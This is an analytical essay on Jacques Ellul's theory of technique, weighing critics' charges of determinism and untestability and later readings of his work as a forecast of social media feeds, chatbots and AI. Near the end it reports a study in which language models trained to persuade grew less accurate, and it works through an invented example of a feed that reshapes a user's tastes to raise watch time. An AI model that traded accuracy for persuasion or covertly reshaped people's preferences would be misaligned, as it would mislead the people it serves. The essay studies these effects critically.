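Critics often call Ellul a determinist, with good reason. He opens his closing chapter by saying that it is "vanity to pretend" anyone can check or guide the technical world. He also wrote that he had not set out to show that man is determined or that technique is bad. A reviewer for *Reason* suggested that removing the negatives from that statement would give a fair summary of the book. Kirkus Reviews, discussing *The Technological System* in 1980, traced his denial of human freedom to his theology, in which grace depends on total alienation from the external world.

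A religious motive wouldn't make Ellul's description false, and in the 1964 foreword he asks critics to say which of his facts are wrong. He says he studies large groups, where individual decisions don't show. Because he extrapolates from present trends, his forecast is only probable. Three things could upset it: a general war that destroyed technological society, an intervention by God, or a growing number of people who understood the threat and resolved to assert their freedom. He thinks the outcome will become inevitable if people live only to adapt and succeed. He describes the book as "a call to the sleeper to awake", but admits that he doesn't yet know how to overcome technique.

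This answers the charge of fatalism well, because it makes the forecast conditional on what people do. But it fits badly with the end of chapter 5, where Ellul argues that acting together requires technical organisation and ends by reconciling rebels to the system. People who wake up have to act together to change a society, so if he is right, it is hard to see what their waking could achieve beyond their own lives.

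The student revolts of 1968 later changed Ellul's mind. *Technique and Control* quotes him as saying, in *Perspectives on Our Age* (1981), that they "showed that we were not truly conditioned". The book describes this delay as surprising, given what campaigners against slavery and for workers' and women's rights had already achieved. These movements relied on offices, printing and publicity, so they extended technique in Ellul's sense, but they also made many people freer. Movements can therefore change important things even if none of them escapes technique.

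### Could anything count against the argument?

The objection that Ellul's argument is untestable is harder to answer. He describes polls in which assembly-line workers, uneasy at first, later say they are satisfied and fear any change. Others take this to mean the workers are happy, but Ellul concludes that the work has depersonalised them. If they had complained, he could have cited the strain of technical life. Revolt raises the same difficulty, because he can read a lack of revolt as adaptation and an actual revolt as a safety valve. He attributes the Swedish disorder of 1956 to technical organisation so perfect that people found it intolerable. He also says that no one will publish a book attacking the dominant forces of technological society. His own book attacked them and was published in Paris and New York, though a defender could reply that publication had made it harmless.

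A better defence is that Ellul's account could be shown to be false. He describes a sequence in which distress gives way to contentment as people lose their initiative, and he says that "impartial psychological investigations" had found adapted workers unable to take risks in any area of life. Researchers could follow workers for several years and see whether those who grew content also grew more passive outside work than similar people in more varied jobs. Ellul names no study of this kind.

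Neither Ellul nor his critics can test the larger claim, that convergence damages the person, without saying what the damage is. Nor can they show whether a contented person has lost anything. Ellul insists that the whole human being must be the criterion, yet he admits that we don't understand very well what man is. He is sure that something is under attack, but concedes that close analysis doesn't reveal what it is.

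The claim that technical society neutralises every revolt is easier to test against evidence, and by Ellul's own account the events of 1968 counted against it. A more modest version of the convergence argument survives. Many methods, each harmless and well meant, can add up to something that nobody chose, so approving each method is not the same as approving the total. This version does not assume determinism, or that people who say they are happy are being harmed without knowing it. Whether the total does harm in a particular case still has to be decided on the evidence.

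## Readings of the chapter as a forecast of algorithms and AI

Ellul ends chapter 5 by predicting that "our deepest instincts and our most secret passions will be analyzed, published, and exploited". Since 2017 several writers have read the book as a forecast of smartphones, social media and AI. Some use his argument about human techniques. Others use only his general idea that people no longer direct technique, which would apply equally to other technologies, such as power stations.

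### Readings that use the human techniques

In November 2017, the writer L. M. Sacasas discussed Ellul's 1963 essay on his blog, The Frailest Thing. He began with nudging, the practice of arranging people's options so that they tend to choose what the arranger thinks best, and called it "merely the calibration of the socio-biological machine". He said the same of life-hacking, mindfulness programmes and nearly every app that promises greater productivity. His description fits when an employer offers staff a mindfulness course instead of cutting their workload, but it fits less well when someone uses a productivity app to finish early and go home.

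In January 2018 Sacasas posted extracts from a 1983 essay by Ellul under the title *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics*. Ellul argues that people can't redirect technique independently because it has already shaped them, for instance by teaching them as children to cross the street at traffic lights. However, people who have learned to obey the lights can still vote to move them.

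Sacasas then turned to chapter 5 itself. He thinks digital technology is the technique of organisation that Ellul expected to unite the others, and that the smartphone brings them all to bear on one person. Ellul saw amusement as compensation for technical life, but Sacasas adds in *All That Is Digitized Must Converge* that games and other diversions now also produce the data on which the system runs.

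The point about amusement adds to Ellul, since a cinema in 1954 could count tickets but couldn't record when each viewer lost interest. The smartphone is weaker evidence of convergence, because a betting app and a budgeting app on the same phone still encourage opposite behavior. They converge in Ellul's sense only if their combined effect pushes the phone's owner in a particular direction.

In his 2024 prelude and notes to extracts from the chapter, Lewis asks readers to reread one paragraph with AI in mind. Ellul says there that pilots of the most advanced aircraft struggled to switch to another type, and concludes that the more exacting a machine is, the more tightly it binds people to it. Chatbots are a poor example of this, because a user can type the same question into a rival product.

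Seron and Fynes (2026), in *Normativity and Productivism*, discuss a more concrete case, AI tools that translate sign language. They point out that an older collection of British Sign Language recorded informal conversations between people from different regions, while its more popular successor shows hearing interpreters signing formally for television. Tools built on such data favour regular, formal signing. A Deaf person who knows that the software misses certain nuances may leave them out, and this reduced signing may become a habit. Meanwhile, hearing institutions have less reason to pay interpreters or learn to sign. This is close to Ellul's account of adaptation, because the signer's adjustment removes the need to change the surroundings.

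Seron and Fynes have no data from users, and they call for research led by Deaf people into how signers respond. They also allow for exceptions such as Be My Eyes, an app that lets people with impaired vision choose between AI and a sighted volunteer. Signers with a similar choice, between AI and an interpreter, would have little reason to adapt their signing to the machine.

The Italian critic Lelio Demichelis (2026) discussed a reissue of Ellul's book in *Jacques Ellul* in April 2026. He quotes the statement that adaptation is the key word of the human techniques, and connects it with the mass collection of data to make behaviour predictable. He calls AI a cognitive form of Taylorism because it turns human knowledge into algorithms. He also complains that people who ask an AI assistant for help no longer have to think. This is almost the reverse of Ellul's complaint that technical society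 demands too much of people, since those who delegate their thinking may lose a skill but are not being equipped to endure a strain.

### Readings that use only the general idea

An article in The Tyee (2018), a Canadian news site, called Ellul the Karl Marx of the twentieth century. It said the average teenager works unpaid for about two hours a day, supplying the data companies need to engineer young people's behaviour. This is close to the subject of chapter 5, but the article cites Ellul mainly as technology's greatest critic.

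Heystee's *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (2023) uses Ellul to answer the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who fears that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control. Heystee argues that technology is already out of control, because society pursues efficiency instead of human ends and has no obvious way to stop. Even if this is true, it doesn't make Bostrom's machine any less likely or dangerous.

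Azaïs's essay *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, written after the release of ChatGPT, comes closer to the idea of adaptation, though it relies mostly on *The Technological System*. Azaïs argues that stories about conscious machines distract people from what AI already does. In his account, engineers break reasoning, speech and decision into tasks that a computer can perform, and people then come to see their own intelligence as a set of such tasks. He thinks AI leads people to act like machines more than it replaces them. Breaking abilities into tasks is a common engineering method, but Azaïs supports his claim about how people change by interpreting myths and public statements, without observing anyone who uses AI.

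In *Being Human in the Technological Society*, Forsberg (2024) uses Ellul's reading of Paul's letter to the Romans to examine social media and AI. *Totalitarian Technics* (2025), a paper on AI systems that write up medical consultations, cites Ellul for the idea of a self-perpetuating system of means. It contrasts him with Mumford, who thought technology could also sustain life.

The latest of these readings comes from *Penser le XXIe siècle avec Jacques Ellul* (2026), a volume of papers from a Bordeaux conference, edited by the political scientist Patrick Chastenet. According to a review by Caraco (2026) in *Jacques Ellul*, AI fits Ellul's definition of technique perfectly, and Chastenet wants people to stop treating it as sacred or inevitable. AI does fit the definition, but this proves little because Ellul defined technique so broadly that any efficient method would qualify. Chastenet's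 advice is more useful and agrees with the 1964 foreword, where Ellul made his forecast depend on what people do.

### Hidden influence on particular decisions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, mention Ellul as an example of criticism on a grand scale and say that their own work "aims smaller". They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Persuasion and coercion are done openly, but we discover manipulation afterwards, if at all.

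This lets them separate cases that Sacasas treats alike. A nutrition label is a nudge, but it is open and helps people think. A cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating customers, though the benefit may justify it. Online, companies can look for each person's weaknesses. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal documents describing Facebook's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements.

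The narrower account gives a regulator something definite to look for, but it leaves out Ellul's central cases, in which people know about an influence and welcome it. Someone who installs an app to help him tolerate a punishing job is adapting in Ellul's sense, although nobody has deceived him. The narrower account also requires somebody to intend the influence, which makes it hard to apply when software finds the means of influence by itself.

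### How behavioural optimisation works

Behavioural optimisation means automatically choosing what a person sees or hears based on its measured or predicted effect on what they do. Social media feeds are a familiar example. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains that platforms choose items largely by the views, clicks and watch time they expect each to produce. The system predicts how a user will respond to each available item and shows the one with the best score. It then records what the user does and updates its predictions before choosing again.

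An invented example shows how this process could change what a person likes. Suppose a video app shows a man one clip per session and tries to maximise the minutes he spends watching. At first he watches a cooking clip for 10 minutes and a clip of quarrelling celebrities for 4. His interest in cooking stays the same, but each celebrity clip he watches adds 2 minutes to the time he spends on the next one, up to 16 minutes.

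A system that optimizes for only the next session always picks cooking, which produces 100 minutes over ten sessions. A system that optimizes for all ten sessions together does better by showing only quarrels. These produce 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 minutes, and then 16 minutes in each of the last four sessions, for a total of 118. Over six sessions, cooking would produce more, 60 minutes to 54, so changing his tastes is worthwhile only over a longer planning period.

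The system can lead the man to care about celebrities without anyone at the company intending it, using only records of earlier users whose interest in quarrels grew as they watched them. By the end he does prefer quarrels, so a manager who checks the figures will find that the app is giving him what he likes. Ellul's worry about the happy school applies here too, because the process that satisfied the man also changed the standard by which he judges.

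This probably does not count as manipulation under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, at least until someone at the company notices the pattern and decides to keep it. Ellul's account clearly covers it, because he never thought that human techniques needed someone to plan them.

The example shows what such a goal can reward, but it doesn't show that any actual platform behaves this way. *Technique and Control* treats social media algorithms as evidence that technique is autonomous, because they optimise themselves once built. But it also says that their programmed goal is to maximise clicks or time on the platform. Executives choose that goal and can change it, so the algorithms are autonomous only in how they pursue it.

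The process meets Ellul's criterion of objectivity better than anything he described in 1954, because the same software works regardless of who runs it. It partly meets his criterion of permanence, because it acts steadily for as long as someone uses the service, but people can leave and few start at birth. Generality is the weakest match, because the system can act only where it controls what people see and can measure their response, which is usually a small part of the day. In one experiment on X (formerly Twitter), half the participants had their feed in view for less than about 19 minutes a day, although the researchers had asked them to use the site daily.

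### What changing a feed does

That experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), also tested whether the ranking of posts affects what people feel. The researchers recruited American X users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which identified political posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. After three days without changes, the researchers moved such posts down for some participants and added more for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. The changes lasted a week, and 1,256 people completed the study.

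On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw less hostility felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. Anger and sadness changed while people were reading, but the researchers found no lasting effect on emotions. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

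Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared ordinary feeds with five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts, reliable news or material that both Republicans and Democrats would value. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy. They could alter feeds only on desktop computers, so they expect a platform could achieve more. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation from chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts or less material from like-minded sources.

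These effects are small and fall far short of Ellul's claim that propaganda can turn people in any direction. But they concern feelings about political parties, and neither experiment tested whether years of optimised feeds adapt people to the technical milieu.

The results also bear on Ellul's premise that one can't act on the techniques themselves. Piccardi and colleagues found no measurable change in time spent on X or in how often people reposted. In the larger study, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A company could apparently make its feed less hostile with little effect on use, so in this case people's surroundings can change.

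Ellul might reply that the improved feeds are human techniques too, since experts use them to improve the feelings of people who mostly don't notice. He wrote that only another campaign, at least as intense, could free a nation from the ideas that propaganda had implanted. The reply is partly persuasive, although these participants had agreed to take part. But every feed has to put posts in some order, and users, courts or legislators can also help choose that order.

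### Where the parallel fails

Ellul's propagandists sent the same slogans to millions of people, whereas a feed can show each user something different. One can reply that the goal is the same for everyone even when the items differ, and that Ellul's counsellors and vocational guides also dealt with people one at a time. His account therefore never depended entirely on uniform messages.

Personal targeting may also matter less than its critics fear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. In some conversations the model was given the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in others it was also given details such as age, education and party. This information helped less than training the models specifically to persuade, which made them up to 51 per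 cent more persuasive, or changing their instructions, which made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive.

The models were most persuasive when they gave a lot of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This looks different from propaganda as Ellul understood it, which worked by reducing ideas to slogans and reflexes. People were responding to what appeared to be reasons, and the danger is that some of those reasons were false.

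The parallel also fails because Ellul expected the state to take over the most important human techniques, whereas private firms run the large feeds and chatbots. His defenders can answer that he also described company counsellors, advertisers and holiday camps, and that a method can adapt people whoever owns it. But ownership affects what it adapts them to. In arguing for convergence, Ellul assumed that a technique would lose support if it hindered production, but a video app can earn money by keeping people awake until two in the morning, even though they are less productive at work the next day. As *Technique and Control* notes, Ellul tends to play down such economic interests.

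A third difference is that social media often agitate people, whereas Ellul expected human techniques to make them calm and contented. Lewis reports this objection from Peter Fallon's book *Propaganda 2.1*, which argues that older propaganda needed agreement but digital propaganda thrives on disagreement and confusion. The best reply is the last sentence of chapter 5, where Ellul says technical society will grant people "the bonus of useless revolt". Someone who spends the evening arguing online may feel rebellious while doing what the platform's owners want.

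That reading fits anger that ends when the user closes the app. But some online anger leads to protests, changes votes or makes compromise harder. Such anger is neither useless nor a sign of a smoothly running society.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so in this case the machine adapts to the person. Ellul anticipated this in general terms. He granted that designers were fitting machines to people and called it a great improvement, but said that people had already changed to suit machines, and that each adjustment on one side led to another on the other. The sign-language case shows how this back-and-forth could happen with AI, but not that it always does. A chatbot that understands clumsy questions requires less adjustment from its users than older software, which accepted only exact commands.

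A better test is whether people come to rely on such systems in ways that change the rest of their lives. If Ellul's view of amusement applies here, lonely people who use a chatbot as a companion would get some relief and then feel less need to change their situation. A survey showing that such users are lonelier than other people couldn't confirm this, because loneliness may lead people to AI companions, the companions may make them lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or give AI companions to a randomly chosen group.
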